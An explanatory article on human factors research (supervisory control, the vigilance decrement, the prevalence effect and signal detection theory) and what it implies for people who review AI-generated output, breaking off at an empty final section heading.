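# Human factors engineering and the review of fallible AI output

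## From operating machines to checking their work

Human factors engineering is the design of equipment, tasks and organisations around what people can and cannot do. It began in military aviation in the 1940s and has since spread to railways, nuclear plants, medical devices and software. Much of its research concerns people who supervise machines that usually work. Office and clinical workers now do the same with AI systems, which produce text, computer code and medical notes that are mostly right. A person has to find the errors before anyone relies on the output.

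### The discipline and its origins

The American psychologist Alphonse Chapanis distinguished human factors from human factors engineering in a definition included in the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's collection *Other Definitions of HF E*. He defined human factors as a body of knowledge about human abilities and limits, and human factors engineering as the application of that knowledge to the design of tasks and jobs as well as tools and machines. The field is also called ergonomics, a term Murrell introduced independently in 1949, according to *The Paradigms for Science Engineering Design Technology and Management* (2015).

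SIOP's *Human Factors* (2024), an overview from the professional society of industrial psychologists, traces the field to the Second World War, when the aim was to make machines fit people. In one early success, Chapanis found after a series of B-17 bomber crashes on runways that pilots were confusing the flap control with the landing gear control, which was nearby and similarly shaped. The remedy was to give each control its own shape, so pilots could tell them apart by touch.

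The US Army Air Forces set up a psychology branch at Wright Field in Ohio in July 1945, where Paul Fitts and Richard Jones studied 460 errors in operating aircraft controls. According to The Mobility Forum's *How Psychologists Helped Make Today's Planes Safer* (2022), they came to see "pilot error" as a mismatch between how others assumed the work should go and how it really went. Their companion study of instruments, the U.S. Air Force's *Psychological Aspects of Instrument Display* (1947), is based on 270 anonymous accounts of mistakes in reading them. In 36 of these, or 13%, someone had misread the altimeter by 1,000 feet, and in another 25 the pilot had accepted the reading of an instrument that was not working. Pilots at every level of experience made such errors, and Fitts and Jones concluded that better instruments should eliminate most of them. The percentages cover only what pilots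 remembered and chose to report, so they don't measure how often each error happened in the air. The lasting change in approach was to examine the equipment when many competent people make the same mistake.

### Supervisory control

Those pilots still flew the aircraft themselves. Over the following decades, computers took over more of the flying and more of the running of power stations and chemical plants, and the people who had done this work began to supervise it instead. Sheridan and Verplank studied this arrangement in remotely operated undersea vehicles in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978). A few years later, the US National Research Council convened nine experts to work out how to do research on it. Their report, *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), describes three waves in the design of control systems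 since the war. Designers first concentrated on displays and controls, then on person and machine as a single control loop, and by the 1980s on systems in which a person directed a computer that controlled the process.

This last kind of work is called supervisory control, in which a person oversees a machine that does the task and steps in when needed. The term comes from an analogy with managing staff. A supervisor gives general directions, and subordinates turn them into detailed actions and report back summaries of the results. Sheridan and Hennessy divide the work into a cycle of planning, instructing the computer, monitoring it, intervening where necessary and learning from the outcome.

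A supervisor cannot follow everything that happens in such a system, so they must decide how much to check. Sheridan and Hennessy observe that this decision depends on how trustworthy the system seems to the supervisor, which may not match how trustworthy it is. Later researchers have often returned to this point. A supervisor who trusts the system too little wastes time checking low-level functions that work well.

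### The ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a five-page paper, is the best-known account of what is wrong with the supervisor's job. Bainbridge wrote mainly about process plants, with examples from the flight deck. She used "irony" to mean a set of circumstances that produces the direct opposite of what one might expect.

Bainbridge argues that a designer who regards operators as unreliable and inefficient will try to remove them from the system. But designers also make errors, which later cause operating problems. Bainbridge could not say how often, because people who had collected the figures were reluctant to publish them. A designer cannot automate everything either. A computer can take over whatever someone knows how to specify in advance, and the operator gets the rest. Nobody chose these remaining tasks to make a sensible job, and often nobody considered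 what support a person would need to do them. The two tasks left are to check that the automation is working and, when it isn't, to take over or call someone more experienced.

Taking over goes badly partly because something has already gone wrong by then, so the operator needs more skill and a lighter workload than usual. But skill fades without practice, and a clumsy intervention creates extra work. An operator who has just been called in by an alarm also hasn't had time to form a current picture of the plant. Bainbridge mentions that manual operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing.

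Monitoring is harder than it looks. Bainbridge concluded from experiments on vigilance that even a highly motivated person cannot effectively watch a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Automatic alarms can replace the watcher, but then someone has to notice when the alarm system fails. Managers can require operators to write down readings at intervals, but this does not help much either, since people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

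Even an attentive operator cannot check in real time that the computer is following its rules, because the company installed it to do the job better than the operator can, working faster, with more variables and by more exact criteria. The operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. If human judgement was too weak to make the decision, there seems little reason to prefer it when the two disagree. Bainbridge calls this "an impossible task". She adds that the job is both very boring and very responsible, and reports that managers at one plant had to be present during the night shift because the operators otherwise switched the process to manual.

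Her remedies are modest and have drawbacks. Operators need alarms for rare events that require a quick response, but a mass of flashing red lights confuses people. Automatic systems should fail obviously, because a controller that compensates for a developing fault can hide it until it is beyond control. If people must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to use methods and work at a pace they can follow, even if this is technically less efficient. Operators also need practice, on the real process or in a simulator. Perhaps the final irony, she suggests, is that the most successful automation, which rarely needs human intervention, may require the most spending on training.

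Bainbridge ran no experiments, and some of her evidence is weak. For example, a conference talk is the source for the result that a computer aid made performance worse because operators still made the decisions themselves and then also had to check the computer. The "impossible task" also depends on speed. A plant operator has to keep up with the process, whereas a reviewer (a person who checks AI output before it is used) can spend an hour on a draft contract if time allows. However, the plant computer followed rules that engineers had written down, so the operator had a standard to check against. A reviewer of a language model's output has no such rules, and for a long text there is often no single correct answer to compare it with.

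### The same job for AI output

The people who supervised plants and aircraft were a small, trained group hired for that job. The people who review AI output are largely its users. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that the companies behind commercial chatbots warn users of possible mistakes and recommend that they check the responses. Everyone who uses these products is therefore expected to check their output. AI agents, programs in which a language model carries out a task over many steps with little direction, also request approval along the way. The same person wants the work finished, judges whether it is right and authorises each risky step. Industry guidelines and policy documents tell this person to audit, review and double-check, but according to Mitchell and colleagues the products provide virtually no means of doing so effectively.

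The five-step cycle of supervisory control fits this work fairly well. Writing a prompt is instructing, reading the result is monitoring, and correcting or rejecting it is intervening. An agent that edits files, observes the effect and continues on its own also meets the strict 1984 definition, in which the computer acts on new information with only general authorisation from its supervisor. A chatbot that returns one draft fits less closely. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a paper on how people oversee agents, treats the change from supervising automated processes to evaluating AI-generated work as an extension of the earlier one.

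It is less clear how far this shift has gone across the whole economy. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) also describes knowledge workers moving from producing content to verifying it, but presents this as the direction suggested by experiments and early adopters, and makes no claim about the labour market as a whole. Software engineers are furthest along. In *Who wants to be the human in the loop?*, Hallsworth suggests that they may be the largest group of knowledge workers whom AI has quickly turned into supervisors, and expects radiologists, compliance officers and teachers to follow. He also cites a Boston Consulting Group survey of 1,488 workers, in which those who did a lot of AI oversight reported 12% more mental fatigue. The survey cannot show whether the oversight caused the fatigue, but the result fits Bainbridge's description of a job that is harder than it looks.

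### How often current models err

People would not need to check AI output if it had no errors. Three tests from autumn 2026 give error figures for one recent model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, that differ more than tenfold.

The lowest error rate comes from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), in which Google researchers asked 18 models 544 elementary questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. GPT-6 Astra failed on 3.2% of single tries. OpenAI itself put the model's hallucination rate, or how often it presents invented or inaccurate content as fact, at 4.2%, compared with 12.2% for its predecessor. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, found that the company had changed the 4.2% to 2% and back in little more than a day, and quoted two Stanford researchers who complained that the accompanying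 documentation did not even give the number of test items.

The third figure is 51%, which the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) reported as the model's hallucination rate on a set of difficult factual questions, down from 92% for the predecessor. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), the current version of the test, defines the rate as wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including those in which the model declined to answer. A rate of 51% therefore does not mean that half of the answers were false. The best accuracy on the current version is 79%, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, and the lowest hallucination rate is 4%, for two Google models. A model with 79% accuracy and a hallucination rate of 50% would answer about one question in ten wrongly. With the same accuracy and a rate of 4%, it would answer fewer than one in a hundred wrongly,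 because it would nearly always decline to answer when it did not have the correct answer. Anyone who quotes an error rate for AI therefore has to specify the task and the denominator.

Kelly and colleagues also measured consistency, which matters more to people who use a model every day. Their questions come in families of four close variants. On a single try, the five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time. When a model had to be right on all 16 tries, four at each variant, those five averaged 86%. If errors were random, a model that is right 97% of the time would get all 16 tries right only 61% of the time, so the failures evidently cluster on particular questions. But among the top 12 models, most families with any failure had exactly one variant that caused trouble, and the model solved the other three every time. A reviewer who has seen a model handle a nearly identical request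 correctly has therefore learned rather little about how it handled the current one.

These error rates do not represent everyday work, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had already failed. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so a person who checks plain text should expect different results. People working alone, without tools, answered 90.8% of the base questions correctly. They were least accurate in mathematics and reasoning and most accurate on images, the reverse of the models' order, so a reviewer's own sense of what is difficult is a poor guide to where a model has made mistakes.

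### Counting the errors that escape

When a reviewer looks at an output there are four possible results. Flagging a wrong output is a hit, and passing it is a miss. Flagging a correct output is a false alarm, and passing it is a correct acceptance. The catch rate is the share of the errors present that the reviewer detects. If a model produces N outputs, a share p of them are wrong, and the reviewer has a catch rate of h, then

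errors that escape = N × p × (1 − h)

If 2% of 1,000 drafts are wrong and reviewers catch half of the errors, the formula gives 1,000 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 10 escaped errors. It counts each wrong draft once, regardless of how much harm the draft does. A better model does not guarantee fewer escaped errors. If the error rate halves to 1% but the office responds by producing 5,000 drafts, 25 errors escape at the same catch rate. The catch rate may also fall, because people tend to demand more evidence before flagging anything when errors are rare.

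A catch rate means little without the false alarms that came with it, since anyone can reach 100% by flagging everything. Signal detection theory, the standard mathematics for this kind of judgement, separates two quantities. Sensitivity is how well someone can tell errors from correct items. Its usual measure is

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where H is the share of wrong items flagged, F is the share of correct items flagged, and z converts each share into a position on the standard normal curve (50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 2% becomes about −2). The criterion is how much evidence someone requires before calling something an error. The table applies both ideas to the same 1,000 drafts, with 20 wrong and 980 correct.

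| Reviewer | H | F | d′ | Wrong drafts that escape | Correct drafts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow to flag | 50% | 2% | 2.1 | 10 | about 20 |
| Quick to flag | 84% | 14% | 2.1 | about 3 | about 137 |
| Better at telling errors apart | 84% | 2% | 3.0 | about 3 | about 20 |

The first two reviewers are equally able. The second lets through seven fewer wrong drafts but raises well over a hundred more false alarms, each of which takes up somebody's time. The third catches as many errors as the second and raises no more false alarms than the first. Telling people to be more careful may well just make them flag more drafts, as the second reviewer does, without making them better at telling right drafts from wrong ones.

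A low catch rate has several possible causes, which call for different remedies. In the vigilance decrement, people get worse at detecting infrequent signals the longer they watch for them. In the prevalence effect, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which can happen even when they have just started. Complacency means checking automation less often than its reliability and the consequences of failure justify. A person with automation bias may look at every item, but relies on the machine's output instead of looking for evidence and making their own judgement. Supervisors who are out of the loop know too little about what the system is doing to step in, and may have lost the skill to do so. In approval fatigue, people receive so many requests that they grant them without examining them. Finally, checking whether an output is right can take more time, effort and knowledge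 than even an alert and sceptical reviewer has.

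## How attention declines during long monitoring

The vigilance decrement is the fall in detection over a long watch. Researchers measure it against the same person's performance at the start, so someone who misses half the signals throughout is a poor watcher but shows no decrement. Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, define vigilance as the ability to monitor one's surroundings for rare but critical events. Their example is driving down a long, straight highway with hardly any traffic. City driving at rush hour also needs attention, but it keeps giving the driver something to respond to.

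Fatigue and distraction also cause misses, but their timing differs from that of the vigilance decrement. Lack of sleep slows people's reactions even on a three-minute test, according to Klein and Feltmate's history of the research, *The vigilance decrement* (2025). The decrement appears in people who start out rested, and a break can remove it. Distraction can happen at any point in a watch. However, Hod (2026), in *Quantitative description of cognitive fatigue in repetitive monotonous tasks*, treats the decrement as a form of cognitive fatigue.

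### Mackworth's clock test

During the Second World War, British radar observers flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay looking for German submarines. They had extensive training and every reason to do well, but they missed more and more submarines as a watch went on. The Royal Air Force asked for a study of the problem, which the psychologist Norman Mackworth began in 1943.

Mackworth's laboratory version replaced the radar screen with a clock. A six-inch pointer moved around a plain white face in equal steps, one per second, and occasionally skipped a step, which observers had to report. Shalev, in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, gives the rate as 12 skips in 20 minutes, while Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat the Mackworth Clock* puts it at about 12 per half-hour. At these rates, only about one movement in 100 to 150 was a skip. Some observers watched for one hour, some for two, and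 others for two half-hour sessions with a half-hour break between them.

*Vigilance and Target Detection*, a US National Research Council chapter written with tank crews in mind, reports that detection accuracy fell by about 10% in the first 30 minutes and declined more slowly over the rest of the two hours. Other laboratories found larger losses. Klein and Feltmate reproduce three curves from experiments with about 30 signals an hour. In one, detection drops from about 85% to 75%, and in the other two from roughly 70% to a little over 50%. Bainbridge's warning that nobody can effectively watch a quiet display for more than half an hour is too strong a summary of these experiments, because most watchers went on detecting most signals. That may well not be enough for a submarine patrol or a nuclear plant.

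Mackworth also tried several ways of keeping people alert. The half-hour break restored performance completely. In another condition, observers kept watch while waiting for a telephone message, which came after an hour and encouraged them to try harder. Shalev reports that waiting for the call made detection worse overall, but that detection rose sharply once the message arrived. It isn't clear whether the encouragement or the interruption was responsible, but the interruption seems likelier because another attempt to raise alertness failed. Observers performed no better when Mackworth told them to expect more signals while an aircraft on a second display was in a danger zone.

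The decline is well known, but its shape is less certain. Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, pooled 37 studies of simple visual signals and wrote that the decline was "more presumed than established". Hardly any experimenters had measured how well people could detect the signal before the watch began. Many had averaged results over 10 to 30 minutes, which hides the period of fastest change. With stationary signals, Teichner found a small loss, nearly all of which occurred in the first 35 minutes or so. Moving signals such as Mackworth's pointer produced larger losses, which Teichner attributed to tired eyes.

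### Why detection falls

Hod calls resource theory the dominant explanation. Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews argued in 2008 that watching is hard, stressful work that uses up mental resources faster than a person can replenish them. The theory fits the effect of event rate, which is the number of items per minute the watcher has to inspect, whether or not they are signals. Faster rates make detection worse and the decrement steeper, even when the proportion of signals stays constant. People also do worse when events arrive at irregular intervals, because they can no longer rest between them.

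Other researchers attribute the decline to too little stimulation. Manly and colleagues proposed in 1999 that monotony lets the mind wander, often without the person noticing. In a later version of the theory, people estimate how often the task will need them and give the rest of their attention to something more rewarding. If boredom causes the decline, a busier task should reduce it. The experiments described in *Vigilance and Target Detection* gave mixed results. Adams and colleagues had people monitor between 6 and 36 sources for several hours and found little or no decrement, although the watchers missed many signals throughout. Jerison, with only three displays, found a decline from the first signal onward. Practice is a better test of the two theories. Fisk and Schneider trained people over several hundred trials until detection became automatic, and the decrement disappeared. Resource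 theory predicts this because automatic detection takes little effort, whereas the boredom theory does not, since extra practice should if anything have made the task more boring.

Alternatively, only the criterion may rise, so that watchers see the signals as well as ever but demand more evidence before reporting one. One reason may be how people practised for the experiments. Teichner notes that signals usually came much more often in practice than in the real test. People would then begin the watch expecting too many signals and adjust as they learned the true rate. Craig reanalysed 30 studies in 1978 and found strong support for this idea. On this account, some of the decrement is a correct adjustment to how rare signals are, and is closely related to the prevalence effect.

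False alarms help to separate these possibilities, because a change in criterion affects both false alarms and hits. Unmistakable signals also help, because only someone who has stopped paying attention would miss them. Researchers call a moment of inattention like this a lapse.

| What changes during the watch | Hits | False alarms | Detection of obvious signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity falls | Fewer | The same or more | Almost unchanged |
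| Criterion rises | Fewer | Fewer | Almost unchanged |
| Lapses become more common | Fewer | Fewer | Worse |

Researchers have tried to apply this logic for sixty years and have long disputed the results, as Klein and Feltmate describe in detail. In 1963 Broadbent and Gregory attributed the effect of time to a stricter criterion, but Jane Mackworth and Taylor found that same year that sensitivity itself fell. To reconcile these findings, Parasuraman proposed in 1979 that sensitivity fell only when events came quickly and the watcher had to compare each one with a remembered standard, such as the normal loudness of a tone. In 1995 See and colleagues pooled 138 experimental conditions and found losses of sensitivity in most of them, well beyond the cases Parasuraman had identified.

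Thomson and colleagues objected in 2016 that many of these losses were artefacts of having almost no false alarms to count. Suppose each half of a session contains 500 events that are not signals, and a watcher starts out reporting 84% of signals and 0.1% of the other events. Midway, the watcher's criterion rises by half a unit on the z scale and nothing else changes. Hits fall to 69%, and the expected number of false alarms falls from 0.5 to less than 0.1, so the experimenter will most likely count zero in both halves. Because z of zero is infinite, the experimenter has to substitute a small number, and uses the same one for both halves. The calculated d′ then drops by 0.5, although the watcher tells signals from other events just as well as before.

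To avoid the problem, Thomson and colleagues asked people to watch a series of words for the names of four-legged animals, and included other animals' names as decoys to attract false alarms. When they compared only targets and decoys, they found a stricter criterion but no loss of sensitivity. In 2021, McCarley and Yamani instead varied the strength of the signals and found evidence of all three changes in the table. According to Hemmerich and colleagues, later studies with the same method confirmed the stricter criterion and the lapses but not the loss of sensitivity. Klein and Feltmate still think it is unwarranted to dismiss sensitivity losses altogether, and older work on fast, memory-dependent tasks gives some support to their view. The evidence is most consistent for a stricter criterion. Lapses alone aren't enough to identify the cause, since an exhausted person and a bored one may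 both stop looking.

### Pilots who monitor

People at work seldom stare at one thing for two hours. In *Vigilance impossible*, Casner and Schooler (2015) studied a realistic case, the airline pilot who monitors while a colleague flies. Airlines created this role after a 1972 crash in which the crew, preoccupied with a burned-out indicator bulb, let their aircraft descend into the Florida Everglades. The monitoring pilot's duties include calling out when the aircraft approaches or leaves an assigned altitude.

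Sixteen Boeing 747 pilots, with an average of 17,844 flying hours, each monitored two arrivals and one approach to an airport in a full-motion simulator. Each segment lasted an average of 16.5 minutes and included three callouts. About every two minutes, an experimenter asked whether the pilot was thinking about the flight or something else.

The pilots missed 35 of 142 callouts, or 25%, and only one pilot missed none. They did no worse on the third callout of a flight than on the first. Their performance depended on what else they were doing when a callout came due. They made 42% of callouts when they were talking or operating equipment, compared with 82% when they were only monitoring.

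Pilots also reported unrelated thoughts 36% of the times the experimenter asked, and did so as often at the start of a flight as later. Their assigned role seems to have contributed. With the highest level of automation on, both pilots were in effect watching the autopilot, but the same people reported unrelated thoughts 21% of the time when they were assigned to fly and 41% when they were assigned to monitor.

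Mind-wandering was not always harmful. The approach had natural gaps between callouts, and pilots fitted 84% of their unrelated thoughts into them. On the arrivals, where one altitude followed directly on another, pilots who reported unrelated thoughts shortly after a callout was due had made the callout 68% of the time, compared with 91% for pilots who were thinking about the flight. Casner and Schooler linked 23 of the 35 missed callouts to another activity, unrelated thoughts or both, but could not explain the other 12.

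This does not prove that experienced people are immune to the decrement. The watches were short, and three callouts per flight make a coarse measure. The experimenter also interrupted the pilots with a question every two minutes, and interruptions are one of the best-established ways to prevent a decrement. The high rate of misses is much firmer evidence. The expert pilots knew that researchers were observing them, yet they missed a quarter of the callouts during watches too short for the decrement to explain much.

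### Breaks, rotation and more active work

Of the ways to reduce this decline, breaks have the best evidence. Mackworth's lasted half an hour, but much shorter ones can work. Jenkins reported in 1958 that a 30-second interruption every five minutes markedly reduced both the fall in detection and the slowing of responses. Mackworth found that telling people how they are doing also reduces the decline. This is difficult outside the laboratory, because somebody has to know which signals the watcher missed.

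Rotating reviewers every half-hour or so should also help, because each person gets a break and a fresh one takes over. Advice on AI review tends to use rotation in a different sense. In American Banker's *Another potential AI problem*, the consultant Leigh Coney recommends moving AI reviews between teams and appointing a weekly "AI skeptic" to look for mistakes. Attention declines within the hour, so a person who reviews for a whole day before handing over gets no relief. New reviewers may still notice things that the old ones overlook through familiarity, which is Coney's reason for also bringing in outside experts. The article reports no experiment to support this advice.

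Giving monitors an extra task does not reliably keep them attentive. Altitude callouts were meant to keep the monitoring pilot involved, but the pilots in the simulator missed a quarter of them. One proposal is to have pilots actively monitor more flight parameters. Casner and Schooler doubt this would help, because their pilots' minds wandered so much despite a formal duty to monitor altitude. They also cite an attempt to support monitoring with electronic checklists, which risked making pilots less engaged by adding automation. An added task can also distract from monitoring, as the drop from 82% to 42% shows. Extra work is most likely to help when it requires people to look at what they are supposed to be checking.

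Changing the signal often improves detection more than trying to change the observer. People detect stronger signals more often, and their detection rate stays more stable over time. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that signals are also easier to detect when they stay visible longer, up to about four seconds.

### Devices that monitor the person

Partly automated cars handle steering and speed but leave the driver responsible for watching the road. Some cars check for this by measuring force on the steering wheel, and others use a camera to follow the driver's head and eyes. If the driver seems inattentive, the car gives a reminder, then a more insistent one.

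In Mackworth's experiment, a single telephone call brought detection back up, so there is reason to expect reminders to help, at least briefly. But the devices measure posture and gaze, which are only stand-ins for attention. People who are busy with a conversation can look straight at something and not take it in, and a camera would count them as attentive. A wheel sensor is even easier to satisfy, because a driver can rest a hand on the wheel while thinking about something else.

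Drivers can also learn what triggers the reminders. A driver who discovers that a small tug on the wheel prevents reminders will get fewer of them without watching the road more closely. A falling number of reminders is therefore weak evidence that they work. Comparing how quickly drivers notice a hazard with and without reminders would be a much better measure.

### Whether the decline carries over to reading

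Shalev introduces Mackworth's work by noting that a spelling mistake is easy to spot in one sentence but harder to spot in a long text. However, reading a text differs from watching Mackworth's clock in almost every respect that makes the clock difficult. A wrong date in a contract stays on the page, whereas the pointer's double step was over in a moment. Readers also set their own pace and can go back. According to Klein and Feltmate, Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detection does not decline over time when signals are not transient. If that holds for documents, a reviewer who misses an error after an hour has probably missed it for some reason other than the time spent reviewing.

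A reviewer could still get worse over a session in two ways. Their criterion can rise as they read page after page without finding an error. Their attention can also lapse, so that their eyes move down the page while they think about something else, and the pilots' results suggest that this can happen even in a short session. The animal-word experiment shows that a criterion can shift when people judge meaning as well as when they judge lights and tones, but its participants saw single words and had no document to reread.

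When reviewers set their own pace, declining attention may show up as faster reading, because a tired or bored reviewer can spend less time on each page. An experiment on AI text would therefore have to place errors of similar difficulty at random points in a long session and record catches, false alarms and reading time for each part of the session. If catches and false alarms both fell while reading time stayed the same, the likely causes would be lapses of attention or a stricter criterion for flagging errors. If reading time also fell, the reviewer might be hurrying. An overall catch rate for the session could not distinguish between these explanations.

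Remarks about bored AI reviewers often mix up different timescales. Patrick Hall of George Washington University told American Banker that people are bad at "boring vigilance tasks" and that someone who comes to work every day and finds nothing wrong will tune out. That change happens over weeks, with a night's sleep between sessions. A half-hour break is the best remedy for the vigilance decrement, which is the decline within a single session, but it would do little for this slower change.

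The radar research applies more directly to people who watch an AI agent while it works. Commands and messages scroll past at a speed the agent sets, most of them are harmless, and the supervisor has to compare each one with what they remember the agent is supposed to do. Parasuraman found that even sensitivity declined when events came quickly and people had to hold the standard in memory. Letting the supervisor pause the agent and read a stable record of its actions would make the task much less like watching Mackworth's clock.

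## Why rare errors are missed

A stable record gives a supervisor time to look for errors, but it does not make them less rare. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is called the prevalence effect. The effect does not depend on time spent watching, so a break does not remove it. Prevalence is the share of items that contain a target, which for a reviewer of AI output is the AI's error rate.

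*Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that airport screeners and radiologists miss rare targets even though each image stays on the screen until they choose to move on. Rarity can also increase the share of targets people miss when the length of the watch stays the same. FMLink's *Carnegie Mellon* (2013) describes an experiment with simulated surveillance video in which people missed about 45% of threats when two occurred in two hours, and 25% when 25 occurred. Most of the missed events were blatant, such as someone brandishing a knife.

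### Rare targets in the laboratory and the clinic

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed the effect in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), using displays somewhat like baggage X-rays. People missed 7% of targets when half the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), Fleck and Mitroff had 20 people look for a tool among pictures of toys, birds, clothing and food. Half the participants could press a key to reverse their previous answer.

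| Displays containing a tool | Missed, no correction allowed | Missed, correction allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

With the correction key, the effect of rarity was no longer statistically significant. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that people had usually seen the tool but had already pressed "absent" out of habit. They doubted that rarity explains missed tumours, because radiologists spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan and so do not fall into the same habit. However, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) reports that in later experiments with more difficult searches, the effect persisted even when people could correct their answers. An undo button is still a simple precaution for anyone approving AI output at speed.

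Radiologists also miss more cancers when cancers are rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 100 old mammograms, half of them with cancer, to the normal work of 14 radiologists. They spread the cases over nine months, so the share of cancers rose only from about 0.3% to 1%. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 cases in one laboratory session, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic.

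The false alarm rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, a difference that could be due to chance. Taken at face value, the figures give a d′ of about 1.4 in the clinic and 1.8 in the laboratory, so the radiologists may have been somewhat worse in the clinic at telling cancers from healthy tissue, as well as stricter about reporting them. The comparison is confounded because a false alarm in the laboratory sent no real patient for further tests, which alone could have made the radiologists readier to flag a case.

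Airport screeners show the same pattern. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes a study in which newly trained screeners inspected five sets of bags. Weapons were scarce in every set except the fourth. The screeners did better on that set, and the improvement carried over to the fifth.

When targets are rare, the most consistent change across studies is in people's criterion, the amount of evidence they require before reporting a target. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that people required much more evidence, a shift of 1.8 standard deviations, but their sensitivity did not reliably change. The true shift is probably smaller, since small studies reported the largest shifts and fewer than half of the eligible comparisons had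 usable data. Consistent with a shift in criterion, people raise more false alarms when 98% of simulated bags contain a target, according to an abstract reprinted in *The Limits of Visual Inspection* (Schneier, 2010). When weapons are rare, people also give up sooner, looking at fewer objects per bag, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*.

The effect does not always appear. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found none in a search for lesions, even among novices, possibly because the task was easy. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned after every item whether they had been right, presumably because the feedback kept confirming that there was nothing to find. Reviewers of AI output seldom get such feedback, so the laboratory figures may overstate the effect on them. In some sorting tasks without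 feedback, people even widen a category as its members become rarer. A reviewer who did this would start flagging trivial matters of style as errors.

### Why an ideal reviewer also misses more

Some of this is sensible behaviour. Suppose each draft gives a reviewer a single impression, x, of how suspicious it looks. For correct drafts the impressions scatter around 0, and for wrong drafts around d′, in both cases on a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1. The likelihood ratio, L, is how many times more often wrong drafts produce a given impression than correct drafts do. If a share p of drafts are wrong, flagging is worthwhile when

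p × L × (cost of a miss) > (1 − p) × (cost of a false alarm)

where each cost is relative to getting that draft right. The reviewer should therefore flag a draft when L is greater than

β = (1 − p)/p × (cost of a false alarm)/(cost of a miss)

With these curves, L = exp(d′x − d′²/2). Setting L equal to β and solving for x gives the cut-off, d′/2 + (ln β)/d′. The hit rate is the share of wrong drafts above the cut-off:

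H = Φ(d′/2 − (ln β)/d′)

Here Φ is the share of the standard normal curve below a given value. Suppose misses and false alarms are equally serious and d′ is 2. When half the drafts are wrong, β is 1 and H is Φ(1), or 84%. When 1% are wrong, β is 99, its natural logarithm is about 4.6, and H falls to Φ(−1.3), or about 10%. The table gives the results for 1,000 drafts.

| Drafts that are wrong | β | Errors caught | Wrong drafts that escape | Correct drafts flagged |
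|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 84% | 79 | 79 |
| 10% | 9 | 46% | 54 | 16 |
| 2% | 49 | 17% | 17 | about 2 |
| 1% | 99 | 10% | 9 | fewer than 1 |

This reviewer is equally skilled in every row. When only 1% of drafts are wrong, even a fairly suspicious draft is more likely right than wrong, and flagging it would on average do more harm than good.

People seem to shift their criterion less than the formula recommends. An ideal searcher who weighed misses and false alarms equally and had the 7% miss rate seen in the 2005 experiment would have a d′ of about 3, and would miss 53% of the targets at 1% prevalence. People missed 30%. Perhaps they treated a miss as worse than a false alarm, as an airport or a hospital would want.

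A heavier penalty for misses than for false alarms is one way to correct the problem. If the penalty for a miss is 99 times as large, β at 1% prevalence returns to 1 and the ideal reviewer again catches 84% of errors. A manager could try to achieve this by rewarding reviewers more for finding rare errors. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that higher rewards improved detection of rare targets, but prevalence had more influence than reward.

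### When the AI improves

When a model makes fewer errors, its reviewers will probably miss a larger share of them. If the number of drafts stays the same, fewer errors will still escape review as long as the miss rate grows by a smaller factor than the error rate shrinks. In the 2005 experiment, the miss rate rose about fourfold while targets became 50 times rarer, so the number of targets missed per 1,000 displays fell from 35 to 3.

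A large enough cut in the error rate always reduces the number of errors that escape review. If reviewers now miss 30% of errors, a fourfold cut would let fewer through even if they stopped reading altogether. Smaller cuts can let more errors through, particularly where misses are serious and reviewers have been flagging freely. Take an ideal reviewer with d′ = 2 for whom a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. When 10% of drafts are wrong, about 1.4 errors escape per 1,000 drafts, and the reviewer flags 521 correct drafts. When the error rate falls to 2.5%, about 1.8 errors escape and the reviewer flags 289 correct drafts. Under that weighting, the reduction in false alarms outweighs the slight increase in escaped errors.

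Review also adds less as the model improves. In the table above, review reduces the share of approved drafts that are wrong from 50% to 16% when the model is poor, but only from 1% to 0.9% when the model errs 1% of the time. An organisation that cites human review as its protection against a very reliable system's errors may be getting almost all of that protection from the system's own accuracy.

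The overall error rate can also hide very rare kinds of error. Mitroff and Biggs studied this in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, using data from Airport Scanner, a phone game in which players search X-rayed luggage. Players found 92% of items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of the 30 items that each appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Mitroff told Medical Xpress (2013) that half of all the bags contained something to find, so players missed the rare items even though they regularly had other items to find. The game cannot fully rule out that some of the rare items were also harder to recognise. If the same holds for text, a reviewer who regularly corrects clumsy summaries may still miss the one wrong drug dose in 5,000 notes.

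### Threat image projection

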